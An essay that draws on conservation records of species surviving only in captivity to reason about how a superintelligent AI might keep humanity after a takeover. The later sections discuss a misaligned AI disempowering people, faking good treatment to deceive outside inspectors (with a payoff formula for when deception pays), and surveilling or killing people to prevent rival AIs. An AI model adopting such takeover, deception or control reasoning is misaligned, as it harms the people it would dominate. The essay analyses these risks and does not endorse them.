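Conservationists usually intend captivity to be temporary. They keep a species safe while its habitat is dangerous and hope to return it before it loses too many of its genes, instincts and traditions. The best evidence on how often this works comes from Smith and colleagues, who traced every species known to have survived only in human care at some point since 1950.

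A study led by Donal Smith found 95 species that had at some point survived only in places such as zoos, aquariums, botanic gardens and seed banks. By 2022, 12 of them had wild populations again, 11 had died out, and 72 still existed only in human care. Smith told Mongabay that failures are about as common as successes. These species are the right group to compare with a humanity that survives only where an AI keeps it, though their record doesn't measure captive breeding in general, because most species in zoos also have wild populations.

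Six of the 11 lost species were snails. Eight of the 12 that returned to the wild were mammals, birds or giant tortoises. These animals attract far more money than snails, though snails may also be harder to keep alive.

Many of the 72 remaining species had too few founders or have too few living members. Geneticists recommend starting a captive population with at least 30 to 50 individuals, but eight of the 13 animal species with good records began with fewer than 30. All living Alagoas curassows, large ground birds from Brazil, descend from three birds. At least seven of the plant species each descend from a single individual. Half of the 30 animal species that Smith and colleagues could count had fewer than 500 members. The effective size of a captive population averages about a quarter of the head count, so a species needs some 1,900 animals to reach an effective size of 500, and four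 in five of the species counted had fewer than that.

Nobody had ever tried to release 41 of the 72 species, including the Socorro dove. A Californian bird keeper received 17 of these doves from a Mexican island in 1925, and the last sighting on the island was in 1972. By 2022 the doves had spent about 37 generations in captivity, which would take humans a thousand years. Species360's *Why Data Matters for Saving Species* puts their number at about 200. If the population had always been that size, with an effective size of about 50, genetic drift alone would have removed about 30 per cent of its heterozygosity.

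The Red List total has changed little since then. In 2022 it had 84 species in the category, ten of which Smith and colleagues think were there by mistake. By early 2026 it had 41 animal species and 46 plant species, and another 64 species possibly belonged there. The list also lags behind events. The latest update, in July 2026, declared Parreys' thermal snail extinct. According to *IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (Fräßdorf, 2026), the snail lived only in a warm Romanian lake that dried up almost completely in 2014. Keepers had collected some of the last snails but couldn't breed them, and the last one died in June 2016, ten years before the list recorded the extinction.

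A species can even go missing in captivity. Species360, which runs the database zoos use for their animals, is asking for help finding anyone who still keeps any of five species on the list.

### What goes wrong

Snyder, Derrickson and colleagues (1996), in *Limitations of captive breeding in endangered species recovery*, listed seven problems. Captive populations often don't sustain themselves, releases often fail, and the animals become domesticated. Programmes are expensive, vulnerable to disease and easily disrupted when the institutions that run them change. Captive breeding can also take the place of better measures. A reply reprinted in Responsible Herpetoculture's *Captive Breeding, Zoos, and Good Sense* (2022) accepts the points about releases, cost and domestication, but argues that some of the others reflect American conditions and don't apply everywhere.

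The Sumatran rhino shows how hard it can be to start a captive population. Between 1984 and 1996, conservationists caught 40 of these rhinos for a breeding programme. By 1997 half had died and no calf had been conceived in captivity. Keepers knew enough to feed and house the animals, but breeding them depended on knowing that females ovulate only in response to mating. Staff at Cincinnati Zoo worked this out, and the zoo bred a calf in 2001.

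Other rescues start too late. In September 2004, conservationists on Maui caught the last known poʻouli, a small Hawaiian forest bird. It died 78 days later without a mate.

Disease is particularly dangerous when a whole species lives in a few buildings. In 1993, biologists collected *Aylacostoma stigmaticum*, a South American freshwater snail, before a new reservoir flooded its habitat. Its last known wild population had disappeared by 1996. In 2011 an outbreak, probably of a virus, killed all the captive snails. Most of the animal species that Smith and colleagues studied live at four institutions or fewer, so one infection or bankruptcy could seriously harm a species.

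Captive animals can also carry disease into the wild. In 2008 Susan Walker and colleagues traced a deadly fungus in the midwife toads of Mallorca to a captive breeding programme, where the toads had apparently caught it from an African frog species. The programme was meant to establish new wild populations, but it also put healthy existing ones at risk.

Nigel Leader-Williams estimated in 1990 that keeping African elephants and black rhinos in zoos costs about 50 times as much as protecting the same number in the wild. This somewhat overstates the case against zoos, because visitors pay to see the animals and might not give the same money to a national park. The cost difference matters more for species that attract no visitors.

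The Catarina pupfish, a small Mexican fish, died out largely through poor coordination. Its only spring dried up in 1994 because people pumped too much groundwater. Several aquariums and hobbyists kept the fish, which was delicate and prone to infections. Each keeper could see its own stock shrinking, but nobody tracked the total. Numbers fell sharply in 2013, and the last fish died the next year. Smith told Mongabay that by the time people realised there was a crisis, it was too late to act.

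Politics can interrupt a programme even after animals have been released. The red wolf is one of the 12 species that Smith and colleagues count as wild again. Its population in North Carolina grew to more than 100, but in 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service stopped releasing wolves under pressure from landowners and state officials. By 2020 the agency knew of only seven wolves in the wild, though zoos had plenty throughout. It resumed releases in 2021 after a court order.

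Snyder and colleagues were especially concerned that captive breeding would displace habitat protection. The Asian houbara bustard may be an example. Breeders in the Gulf states have released thousands of these birds. But Al-Khalaifah and Al-Nasser (2026) report in *Conservation and Captive Breeding of the Asian Houbara Bustard (Chlamydotis macqueenii)* that hunting and desert habitat loss continue, and conclude that captive breeding alone can't ensure the species' recovery. A steady supply of captive-bred birds might even make it easier to keep hunting, though it's hard to know how much people would hunt without that supply.

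The evidence from the great Indian bustard is more mixed. The Wildlife Society describes computer models by Paul Dolman and colleagues that compared keeping a captive population with leaving the eggs in the wild and protecting the habitat well for ten years. In the models, protection did better, and the captive population had a high chance of failing. India nevertheless started collecting eggs in 2019 and had more than 50 captive birds by 2025, so the models look too pessimistic about breeding. But the birds still need habitat where they won't fly into power lines.

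### Programmes that miss their own targets

Valbuena-Ureña, Soler-Membrives and colleagues (2017) explain in *Getting off to a good start?* that zoos' target of retaining 90 per cent of genetic variation should hold until the habitat recovers. A programme for a species whose habitat isn't recovering therefore has no end date.

Captive breeding of the Montseny brook newt had a fairly good start. The newt lives in seven Spanish brooks, and the Catalan government began breeding it in 2007, when more than a thousand adults probably remained. Within ten years, twenty founders had produced over 1,700 young. Valbuena-Ureña and colleagues still found only about three quarters of the wild newts' gene variants in the captive stock. They recommended bringing in more wild newts, which isn't possible for a species that is extinct in the wild.

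In 2009 Caroline Lees and Jonathan Wilcken examined 87 programmes for zoo mammals and found that only about half were breeding fast enough to replace the animals that died. One reason is that programme managers can only recommend transfers and pairings. American zoos carried out 57 per cent of the recommended transfers between institutions, and only 20 per cent of the recommended breedings succeeded, according to a study that Smith and colleagues cite. An animal may be too old to travel, lack a permit, or dislike its partner. The earlier calculations of how much variation careful pairing can preserve hold only if the pairs breed, so real programmes will often do worse.

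In 2021 Judy Che-Castaldo and colleagues reported that most of the American zoo and aquarium populations they studied had not suffered the declines that experts expected. Zoos may have improved their management, or experts may have underestimated what managers could do to help a struggling population.

Zoo populations may still be developing slower problems. In 2026 João Pedro Meireles, Marcus Clauss and colleagues reported that many mammal populations in European and North American zoos have been ageing since 1970, and that a smaller share of their females now breed. This is partly a result of good care. Zoo animals live a long time and space is limited, so zoos use contraception or keep the sexes apart to avoid producing young they can't house. Old animals then fill the places, and some females lose their fertility after years without breeding, as the northern white rhinos did. A population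 can stay the same size until few of its animals can reproduce. Clauss has argued that zoos should let more animals breed and kill the surplus, which many visitors would find unacceptable.

A human population with a fixed maximum size would face the same arithmetic. If there is room for 10,000 people and each lives for 80 years, they can have about 125 births a year. If better medicine doubled their lifespans, they could have only about 63.

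### How often releases succeed

Five reviews of how released animals fared reached very different results (Griffith et al. 1989; Beck et al. 1994; Fischer and Lindenmayer 2000; Jule et al. 2008; Morris et al. 2021).

| Review | What it covered | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | Releases of birds and mammals, 1973 to 1986 | A self-sustaining population | 86 per cent for native game species, 44 per cent for threatened or sensitive species |
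| Beck and colleagues | 145 projects with captive-born animals | At least 500 wild animals without human support, or a formal forecast that the population would last | 11 per cent |
| Fischer and Lindenmayer | 116 reintroductions | A self-sustaining population | 26 per cent succeeded, 27 per cent failed, 47 per cent unknown |
| Jule and colleagues | 45 projects with carnivores | Survival of individual animals after release | 32 per cent for captive-born animals, 53 per cent for wild-caught ones |
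| Morris and colleagues | 514 releases of land vertebrates | A standardised judgement of success or failure | About 75 per cent since the 1990s |

Much of the difference comes from how each study defined success. Beck and colleagues would not count a growing population of 300 animals as a success if its managers still gave it some food. Fischer and Lindenmayer couldn't classify almost half of their cases, often because the projects were too recent. Leaving those cases out raises their success rate from 26 to 49 per cent. Morris and colleagues' figure of 75 per cent is probably too high for captive-born animals, because they included many releases of wild-caught animals and people may be less likely to publish failed projects. The figure may also reflect real improvement, since managers have learned to release more animals and prepare them better.

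Wild-caught animals tend to do better after release than captive-bred ones. Griffith and colleagues found that releases succeeded 75 per cent of the time with wild-caught animals and 38 per cent with captive-reared ones. Fischer and Lindenmayer's review found rates of 31 and 13 per cent. Jule and colleagues found that captive-born carnivores were especially likely to starve, catch diseases or fail to avoid predators and competitors. The comparison isn't entirely fair to captive breeding, because people tend to use captive-born animals for the rarest species, which face the worst threats. But once a species is extinct in the wild, captive animals are the only ones available to release.

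The quality of the release site seems to matter about as much as where the animals come from. In Griffith and colleagues' data, 84 per cent of releases into excellent habitat succeeded, compared with 38 per cent of those into fair or poor habitat.

### The Spix's macaw

The Spix's macaw is a small blue parrot from the dry woodland of north-eastern Brazil. Settlers cleared much of the woodland, and trappers sold the birds to collectors. By 1990 searchers could find only one wild bird, a male that had paired with a female of another species. Conservationists released a captive female for him in 1995, but she disappeared within weeks. He was last seen in October 2000.

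By then most of the remaining macaws belonged to private collectors. Smith and colleagues trace the captive population to 17 wild birds, of which only seven have living descendants. Brazil set up a committee in 1990 to coordinate breeding with the owners, but it dissolved in 2002 after they quarrelled. Over the next two decades, a German organisation, the Association for the Conservation of Threatened Parrots (ACTP), acquired most of the birds. In 2020 it flew 52 of them to a new breeding centre in Brazil under an agreement with the government. The centre released 20 macaws in 2022, and some of them later raised chicks in the wild.

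The partnership then broke down. In 2023 ACTP sent 26 macaws to the Ambani family's private zoo in India without Brazil's consent. Brazil's conservation agency, ICMBio, let its agreement with ACTP lapse the following year. The government regarded the macaws as part of a national recovery programme, but it had never owned most of them.

In 2025, tests found circovirus, which damages parrots' feathers and immune systems and has no cure, in the wild flock. ICMBio cancelled the next release and, after months of argument, had the 11 free-living macaws recaptured. This again left no Spix's macaws in the wild, 25 years after the last wild male disappeared. All 11 birds tested positive. The agency fined the breeding centre about 1.8 million reais, alleging dirty feeders and staff without protective clothing. The centre denied negligence.

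The macaws had coped better than many captive-bred birds. They found food, formed pairs and raised young. The project failed because of the virus and because the people involved couldn't agree who should control the birds.

### Three species that returned

The Arabian oryx, a white antelope, disappeared from the wild in 1972 after hunters chased it across the desert with cars and automatic rifles. Conservationists had prepared for this by starting a breeding herd in Arizona ten years earlier, and Arab rulers had herds of their own. According to Smith and colleagues, the world population descended from 17 wild-caught founders. Oman released its first oryx in 1982 and hired local Harasis tribesmen to guard them.

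By 1996 there were about 450 oryx in Oman's sanctuary, and most reviewers would have called the project a success. Poachers then began catching them to sell to private collectors. Only about 65 were left in 2007, when Oman cut the sanctuary's area by 90 per cent and UNESCO removed it from the World Heritage List. The species survived because other countries had also released oryx, some of them into fenced and guarded reserves. More than a thousand now live in the wild, and the Red List moved the species to the safer category of vulnerable in 2011.

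Przewalski's horse disappeared from the wild in 1969. Its captive population came from 12 wild founders, 11 of them caught between 1899 and 1902. A Dutch foundation bred horses for release, and Mongolia began taking them back in the 1990s. In Hustai, one of the main release sites, the government created a reserve where the horses faced less competition from livestock. About 1,360 of the roughly 2,500 surviving horses are now in the wild. They are still vulnerable, and about two thirds of those in one Gobi reserve died in the severe winter of 2009–10. In China the horses still count as captive because managers feed them through the winter.

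The California condor returned even though people have only partly removed the original threat, lead poisoning from ammunition fragments in the carcasses condors eat. Biologists had caught every remaining condor by 1987, and 14 birds founded the captive population. Releases began in 1992, but the young condors kept approaching people and hitting power lines, so managers brought them all back in 1994. They resumed releases the next year and trained birds to avoid power lines with dummy poles that gave a mild shock. More than 350 condors now live in the wild.

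In 2012 Myra Finkelstein and colleagues found that about a fifth of California's free-flying condors had enough lead in their blood each year to need treatment. They concluded that the population was growing only because of constant management. Staff catch condors, test their blood and treat those with lead poisoning. The programme has spent more than 35 million dollars. California has banned lead ammunition for hunting since 2019, but condors also feed in neighbouring states and some hunters ignore the ban.

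In all three cases, people reduced the original threat or kept treating its effects, and somebody paid for the work for decades. Three well-known successes can't prove that this is enough, especially since all three are large, popular animals. But the failures fit the same explanation. The Hawaiian crow has had decades of funding, yet hawks still killed released birds. Black-footed ferrets breed well in captivity, but plague keeps destroying the prairie dog colonies where they are released. The red wolf declined again when the responsible agency withdrew its support.

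Conservation funding usually has to continue after a population recovers. Fräßdorf reports that the numbat, an Australian marsupial, has recovered from about 300 animals to between 2,000 and 3,000, helped by captive breeding at Perth Zoo. It would quickly decline again if people stopped controlling foxes and cats.

### Somewhere to return to

For many species that are extinct in the wild, the old habitat is largely gone. In *Addressing Threats and Ecosystem Intactness to Enable Action*, Dalrymple, Abeli and colleagues (2023) matched all 84 species then listed as extinct in the wild to the natural regions they came from. They found that 61 per cent came only from regions with little intact habitat, and most of those regions were still deteriorating. Only 25 species came from at least one region with a moderate or high share of intact habitat. Even there, other dangers could remain, such as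 the invasive species, introduced genes and diseases that had contributed to the disappearance of 35 of the 84 species.

Measuring intact habitat by region is a coarse method, because a region with little of it may still contain one good valley, which could be enough for a snail. An apparently intact forest can also be unsuitable for a species. On the Pacific island of Guam, introduced brown tree snakes ate most of the native birds. In 1998 managers released captive-bred Guam rails, which are flightless, inside a snake barrier, but a typhoon destroyed the barrier in 2002. The rails now have a self-sustaining population on a small island without the snakes. Conservationists have also released Guam kingfishers on Palmyra Atoll, thousands of kilometres away, because Guam is still unsafe.

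The Kihansi spray toad depended on the mist from one waterfall in Tanzania. Around 2000, a hydroelectric dam diverted most of the water. Biologists took 499 toads to American zoos, where they eventually bred well. Meanwhile, engineers installed sprinklers in the gorge to replace the mist. Toads have been returning to the gorge since 2012, but they now need the sprinklers as well as the forest.

In *Captive for Life*, Braverman (2014) draws on interviews with leading conservation biologists to ask whether captivity can be a fate worse than death for wild animals. A species held only in captivity may be safe for now, but it no longer lives where it evolved or helps sustain the plants and animals there.

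This affects the option-value argument, because the forest calculation assumed that a government that waited could still choose later and would act on what it learned. A captive population can return to the wild only if the programme lasts, the threat recedes and the release succeeds. If a programme has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing its support for good, it has a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. If there is also an even chance that the habitat recovers in that time, and an even chance that the release succeeds, the overall chance of return is about 9 per cent. These chances aren't really independent, since a country that pays for breeding may also protect habitat, but a few moderate risks can still make a return unlikely.

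Humans kept by an AI would depend on similar conditions. Campaigners sued the US Fish and Wildlife Service when it stopped releasing red wolves, and won, but nobody could do that to an AI that held all the power. An AI that kept people in case they proved useful would be doing so for its own benefit, and could study them or put them to work without releasing anyone. People could regain their independence only if the AI also wanted that and had left them somewhere they could live without its help.

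## Which of these losses would a far more capable steward avoid?

Zoos, gardens and gene banks have lost genes, habits and whole species for several reasons, only some of which would apply to a superintelligence. A zoo with 50 tigers usually has no room for 500, but a superintelligence that kept only 50 people would be doing so by choice.

| Cause of loss | Examples from conservation | What a far more capable steward could do |
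|---|---|---|
| Too few resources | Genetic drift in small populations; old animals filling the places that young ones need; species held at only a few institutions | Keep many more people, in many places |
| Too little knowledge | Sumatran rhinos that died before anyone learned how to breed them; mice that became worse mothers when researchers selected for calm | Predict most such mistakes, or notice them early |
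| The steward's motives | Neglect of unpopular species; red wolf releases that stopped under political pressure | Avoid the loss only if it wants to |
| Being kept at all | Loss of skills that an animal needs only when nobody looks after it; for people, loss of self-government | Interfere less, which means giving up some control |

Once a steward can easily prevent a loss, whether it does so depends on what it wants. Greater capability would therefore prevent most losses caused by a shortage of money, space or understanding, but not those caused by the steward's aims or its power over people. It could make some of the latter worse, because a more skilful steward could breed people faster and control them more completely.

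Even a superintelligence can't recover information that no longer exists. If everyone who spoke a language is dead and nobody recorded it, the AI could at best make a good guess.

### What better technology could repair

Genetic losses would probably be the easiest to repair. A person's genome differs from the standard reference sequence at four to five million places, and in 2009 Scott Christley and colleagues compressed one man's differences into about 4 megabytes. At that size, records for eight billion people would fit in about 32 petabytes, within the capacity of one large data centre. An AI that sequenced everyone could keep a population of only fifty people and still have a record of nearly every gene variant that people carry today.

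To use those records, the steward would have to write the variants into embryos. The company eGenesis has made 69 edits to the genome of pigs it breeds for kidney transplants. Recreating one person's genome would take millions of edits, so a steward would probably build whole chromosomes from scratch, as biologists have done for yeast. It could also use the records to undo adaptation to captivity, by comparing each generation with the original population.

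The steward would still have to decide what to restore. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria and two copies cause a serious disease, so a steward that had abolished malaria might leave the variant out. In 2025 Colossal Biosciences presented three pups as dire wolves, a species that died out more than 10,000 years ago. The pups were grey wolves with 20 genetic edits, chosen to reproduce visible features such as size and coat, and they lacked most of the other differences between the two species. A much better engineer could restore the rest, but it might stop once it had the features it cared about.

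A far more capable steward could also easily provide more living space. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed rotating habitats several kilometres wide and estimated that the asteroids held enough material to create thousands of times the Earth's land area. With even a few of these habitats, a steward could let the population grow large enough to almost stop genetic drift, and could keep separate populations so that no single disease or accident killed everyone.

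The steward could also help with learned skills. Young honeyeaters needed one tutor for every four pupils, and an AI could give every child a private tutor in any recorded language or craft. But the children would then learn from the steward, and any mistake or preference in its teaching could reach all of them at once. A tutor also could not teach people to run their own courts while the steward settled every important dispute.

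### What each motive gives a reason to preserve

Each of the motives an AI might have for keeping humans would preserve something different.

| Motive | How many people | How unaltered | How free | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible use | Enough to cover whatever might be useful; none if stored scans will do | Unaltered until the AI knows what it wants, then perhaps bred for it | Free only where control would spoil the use | Until the AI finds a substitute or rules out any use |
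| Scientific interest | One population or several; for history, perhaps only records | Unaltered in a comparison group, altered in experiments | Free if the AI is studying free societies | While people teach it more than other subjects would |
| Trade or reputation | As many as the buyer or observer wants | As the buyer or observer requires | As free as outsiders can check | While payments continue or an observer might appear |
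| Slight caring | Possibly everyone now alive | Depends on exactly what the AI cares about | Depends on whether it cares about people's own choices | Indefinitely, if its values stay the same |

An AI that kept people for possible use might treat them like livestock. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* accepts that such an AI might "farm" humans to preserve the chance of benefiting from them, but argues that they could flourish, much as domestication has spared Bengal cats from constantly looking for food. This is a poor example because there were never wild Bengal cats whose lives domestication could improve. Breeders created Bengals in the twentieth century by crossing domestic cats with wild leopard cats, because they wanted a pet that looked like a leopard.

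Scientific interest could lead a steward to preserve much more of humanity, or almost nothing. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that valued humans as relics might keep their brains in storage, or only a digital record of how their atoms were arranged. That would be enough for an AI interested only in history, since the events it studied would already have happened. An AI that wanted to know what people would do next would need living people, and it would have to leave some of them alone as a control group. This is probably the motive most favourable to human freedom that an indifferent AI could have, but it would protect only the people in the control group.

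Trade could replace one steward with another. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most plausible way for people to live on after a takeover is for the AI to store records of them, meet aliens far away and sell a copy. The aliens might then run digital humans for their own purposes.

Of these motives, only slight caring could directly favour everyone now alive, but the AI might care in the wrong way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction, and another that holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. A third counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes. They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions, and the examples don't establish how likely such outcomes are. Any AI capable of running a planet would know that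 people objected to such treatment, but the outcome would depend on whether it cared about their objections.

### Could outsiders check how people were living?

An AI that spared humans to impress other powers would benefit only from what those powers could observe. If they couldn't tell contented people from people forced to look contented, the AI could mistreat its humans and still get the same benefit. It could even kill all the humans and send out convincing recordings.

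Humans have faked good treatment before. In June 1944 the SS let a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross and two Danish officials visit Theresienstadt, a ghetto and concentration camp for Jews. Before the visit, the SS sent thousands of prisoners to Auschwitz to make the camp look less crowded, and made others plant gardens, paint houses and rehearse. The Red Cross delegate wrote a favourable report.

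Suppose an AI gains R if outsiders believe that it treats people well, and loses L if they catch it faking. Good treatment costs k, faking costs c, and outsiders detect a fake with probability q. If outsiders believe whatever they can't disprove, honest treatment brings R − k and faking brings (1 − q)R − qL − c on average. The AI should therefore treat people well only if

q(R + L) > k − c.

If good treatment takes a billionth of the AI's whole future, faking uses almost nothing, and R and L together equal a millionth, then a one in a thousand chance of detection is enough to make honesty worthwhile. But if letting people live freely also carried a one in a million risk that they would make the AI lose everything, k would be about a thousand times higher, and the AI would do better to fake even if outsiders were certain to find out.

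Outsiders may know that the evidence is easy to fake. If so, they will ignore it, and the AI will have no reputation to gain by treating people well.

One reply is that an AI wanting outsiders' trust would make human welfare easy to check. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why this can work. A seller with good apples has a reason to open the box. Buyers then assume that closed boxes contain worse apples, so the best of the remaining sellers open theirs, and eventually only the worst boxes stay closed. An AI that treated people well could invite inspectors, keep records that are hard to alter and let people speak to visitors in private. Outsiders could then treat secrecy as a bad sign.

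This works only if an open box is good evidence, which is harder to arrange with people than with apples. The Red Cross now insists on private interviews and repeat visits when it inspects prisons, but private interviews reveal little if the AI has bred or raised people to approve of it. Inspectors would need to know what humans were like before the takeover, but they might arrive millions of years after it, and the AI might own all the records. The reply is more convincing if several AIs share power from the start and watch each other, because they would have independent records and could inspect people immediately.

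### Would kept humans live well?

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov argues that a technologically mature AI would gain nothing by making human lives worse. Farmed animals suffer as a side effect of people getting something useful from them, and conquered peoples have often suffered for the same reason, but such an AI would have no use for humans. If it gave them any resources at all, using those resources well would take little extra effort. Nesov still regards the outcome as a great loss, because people would permanently have only a tiny part of the universe and couldn't grow to match the AIs in charge.

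Most animals in human hands are farmed, since people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year. But human tastes also harm animals. People love pugs, and breeders have given them such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. In 2022 the Royal Veterinary College in London reported that pugs were almost twice as likely as other dogs to have at least one health disorder in a year. An AI with no use for people might still harm them by breeding them into something it found appealing.

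The argument also gives little reassurance to people who expect an AI to keep humans because they might be useful, since an AI that did find a use for humans could treat them like farm animals. Nesov relies instead on AIs caring slightly about humans. He suggests that AIs trained on human writing might feel about us as we would about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most people wouldn't want to die out if they could save it safely and with few resources.

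In a reply to readers, Nesov gives humanity about a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a 2 per cent chance of getting a significant part of the universe, and a 1 per cent chance of a future seriously at odds with what people want. That leaves a chance of more than three quarters for a comfortable life without power. These are one person's guesses, and they count descendants who may not be biological as part of humanity. Nesov accepts that a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone now alive die and later restart humanity from genetic data, with AIs standing in for the first human society.

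### Preventing a rival AI

An AI with no other reason to harm people might still restrict them for its own safety. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing people would be easier than monitoring them all for attempts to build a second superintelligence, which they would try to hide. A very powerful AI could easily monitor everyone, but it would then have a reason to continue for as long as people existed.

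At first the restrictions might be narrow. Training a powerful AI takes advanced computer chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the best of them. A steward that controlled those machines could leave most of life alone. But if people found ways to build a dangerous AI with ordinary computers, the steward would have to inspect more laboratories, limit what students learned or read private messages. It might also keep the population too small to support a chip industry, deliberately causing the kind of genetic and cultural loss that zoos suffer for lack of space.

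Nesov suggests that an AI could make people harmless without altering their minds, perhaps by denying them direct access to the physical world, as in a simulation. They could then think and say what they liked but would have no independent way to learn what was happening outside.

### What people can do that captive animals can't

A tiger can refuse to breed, but it can't explain why or persuade other tigers to join it. People can describe what they are losing, record it for their grandchildren, plan for a future they won't live to see and organise against a decision. A steward that wanted to treat them well could therefore learn far more from them than a zoo can learn from a tiger. But the same abilities would give a steward that didn't want to treat them well a reason to control what they said and whom they met, which zoos don't need to do with their animals.

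People also value governing themselves. Manuel Quezon, later president of the Philippines, said under American rule that he preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. Not everyone would choose that, but a steward that offered only comfort would ignore something many people have risked their lives for.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a kind AI would make people unfree. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis, even if it never does. A pet allowed to roam the house is still dominated, because its owner can shut the door at any time. For Pettit, people under a power are free only if they can effectively contest its decisions, and people could not do that against a superintelligence. Sparrow expects that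 they would flatter it instead, to lower the risk that it turned against them.

On another common view, people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want, so a steward that never interfered would leave them free. To make people free in the first sense, the steward would instead have to give them power that it can't take back, which a far stronger AI may be unable to do even if it wants to.

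*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that people could still make their own decisions in a world run by a superintelligence. The laws of physics carry out everything a person does, yet the person still decides. An AI could carry out human decisions in a similar way if it didn't rewrite people's minds or steer them. One reader replied that people would come to defer to the AI and stop developing the skills that good decisions require. To prevent this, an AI would sometimes have to refuse to help.

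### Confinement at Wybalenna

Powerful states have confined some peoples and left others alone. Each had its own politics and history, and comparing them with captive animals does not lessen that. The states were far less capable than a superintelligence, so their record is better evidence about motives and control than about medicine.

In the early 1830s, after a war over land, the British colonial government of Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania, moved most of the surviving Aboriginal people to Flinders Island. Officials persuaded some with promises and forced others at gunpoint. From 1833 they lived at a settlement called Wybalenna. The National Museum of Australia's *Residence of the Aborigines, Flinders Island, by John Skinner Prout, 1846* lists 134 exiles, of whom 47 remained when the settlement closed in 1847. Counts that include later arrivals put the total at about 180 and the deaths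 at about 130.

Many of the exiles died of infections that doctors at the time didn't understand and couldn't treat, and a far more capable steward could have prevented those deaths. But staff warned the government as early as 1834 that the housing was cold and damp, the water unwholesome and the food inadequate. The government didn't fix these problems, and in 1839 it halved the settlement's funding. Neither ignorance nor poverty explains these decisions, since the government had been warned and the colony was growing rich on the exiles' land.

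Other losses were part of the plan. Officials gave people British names, discouraged them from hunting and took children from their parents to teach them English and Christianity. At an earlier camp on the island, an officer had let people hunt, hold ceremonies and build their own well-ventilated shelters, and only four of about 80 died over some months in 1832. In 1833, at least 30 people died at Wybalenna, where families lived in small, crowded rooms. The two camps aren't directly comparable, because many new arrivals had just come through harsh journeys and holding camps, but letting people live in their own way may have protected their health too.

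The exiles kept more of their own life than their keepers intended. In *'Me Write Myself'*, Stevens (2017) drew on their letters, sermons and newspaper and found that they maintained their languages and culture while taking up the European practices they chose. Libraries Tasmania's *Walter George Arthur (c.1820–1861) and Thomas Brune (c.1823–1841)* describes the newspaper, the *Flinders Island Chronicle*, as the earliest by Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people in Australia. Outsiders can overlook what confined people say even when the documents survive. In 1987 the historian Brian Plomley still wrote of the exiles that "They recorded nothing themselves".

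In 1846 eight men signed the *Petition to Her Majesty Queen Victoria, 17 February 1846*, which asked her not to let a former superintendent, Henry Jeanneret, return. They accused him of threatening to shoot people, withholding rations and jailing many of them "because we would not be his slaves". They also reminded the queen that they were free people who had given up their country under an agreement and had kept their side of it. The Museum of Australian Democracy's *Henry Jeanneret* records that he lost the post again in 1847. Later that year the government closed Wybalenna and moved the survivors to Oyster Cove on the Tasmanian mainland, where conditions were little better.

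The petitioners had some success because Jeanneret answered to a governor, who answered to London. People under a dominant AI would have no higher authority to petition. They might still appeal to a rival AI if several shared power, or to the AI itself if it cared what they thought.

Thousands of descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians live today, though many people later believed that Aboriginal Tasmanians had died out. Many descend from women who lived with sealers on nearby islands, often after the sealers had abducted them. Some descend from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born at Wybalenna, had eleven children and recorded songs in her own language on wax cylinders around 1900. If the colony had managed to bring everyone into one settlement, fewer families and less of their culture would have survived.

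### Leaving people alone on North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel is a small Indian island in the Andamans, in the Bay of Bengal. Its inhabitants, whom outsiders call the Sentinelese, usually drive visitors away. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took an elderly couple and four children from the island to Port Blair. All of them fell ill and the couple died, so he sent the children back with presents. They may have carried the infection home with them.

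Indian officials occasionally visited North Sentinel Island from 1967, bringing gifts such as coconuts, and in 1991 some islanders took the coconuts from their hands. The government ended the visits a few years later. Other Andaman peoples had suffered terribly from contact. The Great Andamanese numbered several thousand when the British founded a penal colony in 1858, and only 19 by 1961. Indian law now bans outsiders from coming within five nautical miles of the island. When islanders killed an American missionary who landed in 2018, India did not punish them.

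India could easily take over the island, but it uses its power mainly to keep outsiders away. The islanders choose their own food, families and leaders, and keep their language in use. India doesn't know how many of them there are, and estimates range from a few dozen to a few hundred. After the 2004 tsunami, it sent a helicopter to look for survivors, and a man on the beach threatened it with a bow and arrow. So a steward doesn't have to manage people's lives to learn that they are alive and able to object.

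The policy also leaves the islanders without vaccines or surgery, and nobody has been able to explain these to them and ask whether they want them. Their protection isn't secure, either. Fishermen poach nearby, and an American tourist landed briefly in 2025. A future government could repeal the ban without the islanders knowing that it had ever existed. India dominates them by Pettit's standard, even though they may be among the least governed people in the world in their daily lives. If an AI left humanity alone, people could live just as freely and be just as exposed to a change of policy, though they would probably know that they were exposed.

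### An enclosure or the Earth

An AI that followed India's example would leave people where they are. Billions could stay alive, preserving almost all of humanity's genetic variation. Families, languages, hospitals and courts would continue, whereas the few thousand people who happened to be in a shelter would have to rebuild most of these themselves.

People on a liveable Earth could also survive the kind of neglect that Redwood Research considers possible, because they could go on growing food without the AI. People in a sealed shelter could die within days if the AI stopped maintaining their air supply.

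An enclosure could protect people from each other, from the AI's industry and from wars between AIs, and several enclosures in different places could survive a disaster that ruined the Earth. An AI that feared people would build a rival might also allow them more privacy in a habitat that contained nothing they could use to build one.

Staying on Earth wouldn't guarantee people much freedom. Rangers already decide how many animals may live in some wild reserves, and an AI could leave everyone on Earth and still control their births, schools and governments. It could also take the planet gradually, as Oman took land from its oryx when it cut their sanctuary by 90 per cent.

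The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so even an AI that surrounded the Sun with machines could spare enough for people to live on. But leaving people in place would require the most restraint early on, when the AI had the fewest alternatives and the most reason to hurry. North Sentinel contains little that India needs, whereas an AI's first factories, power stations and mines would be on the Earth.
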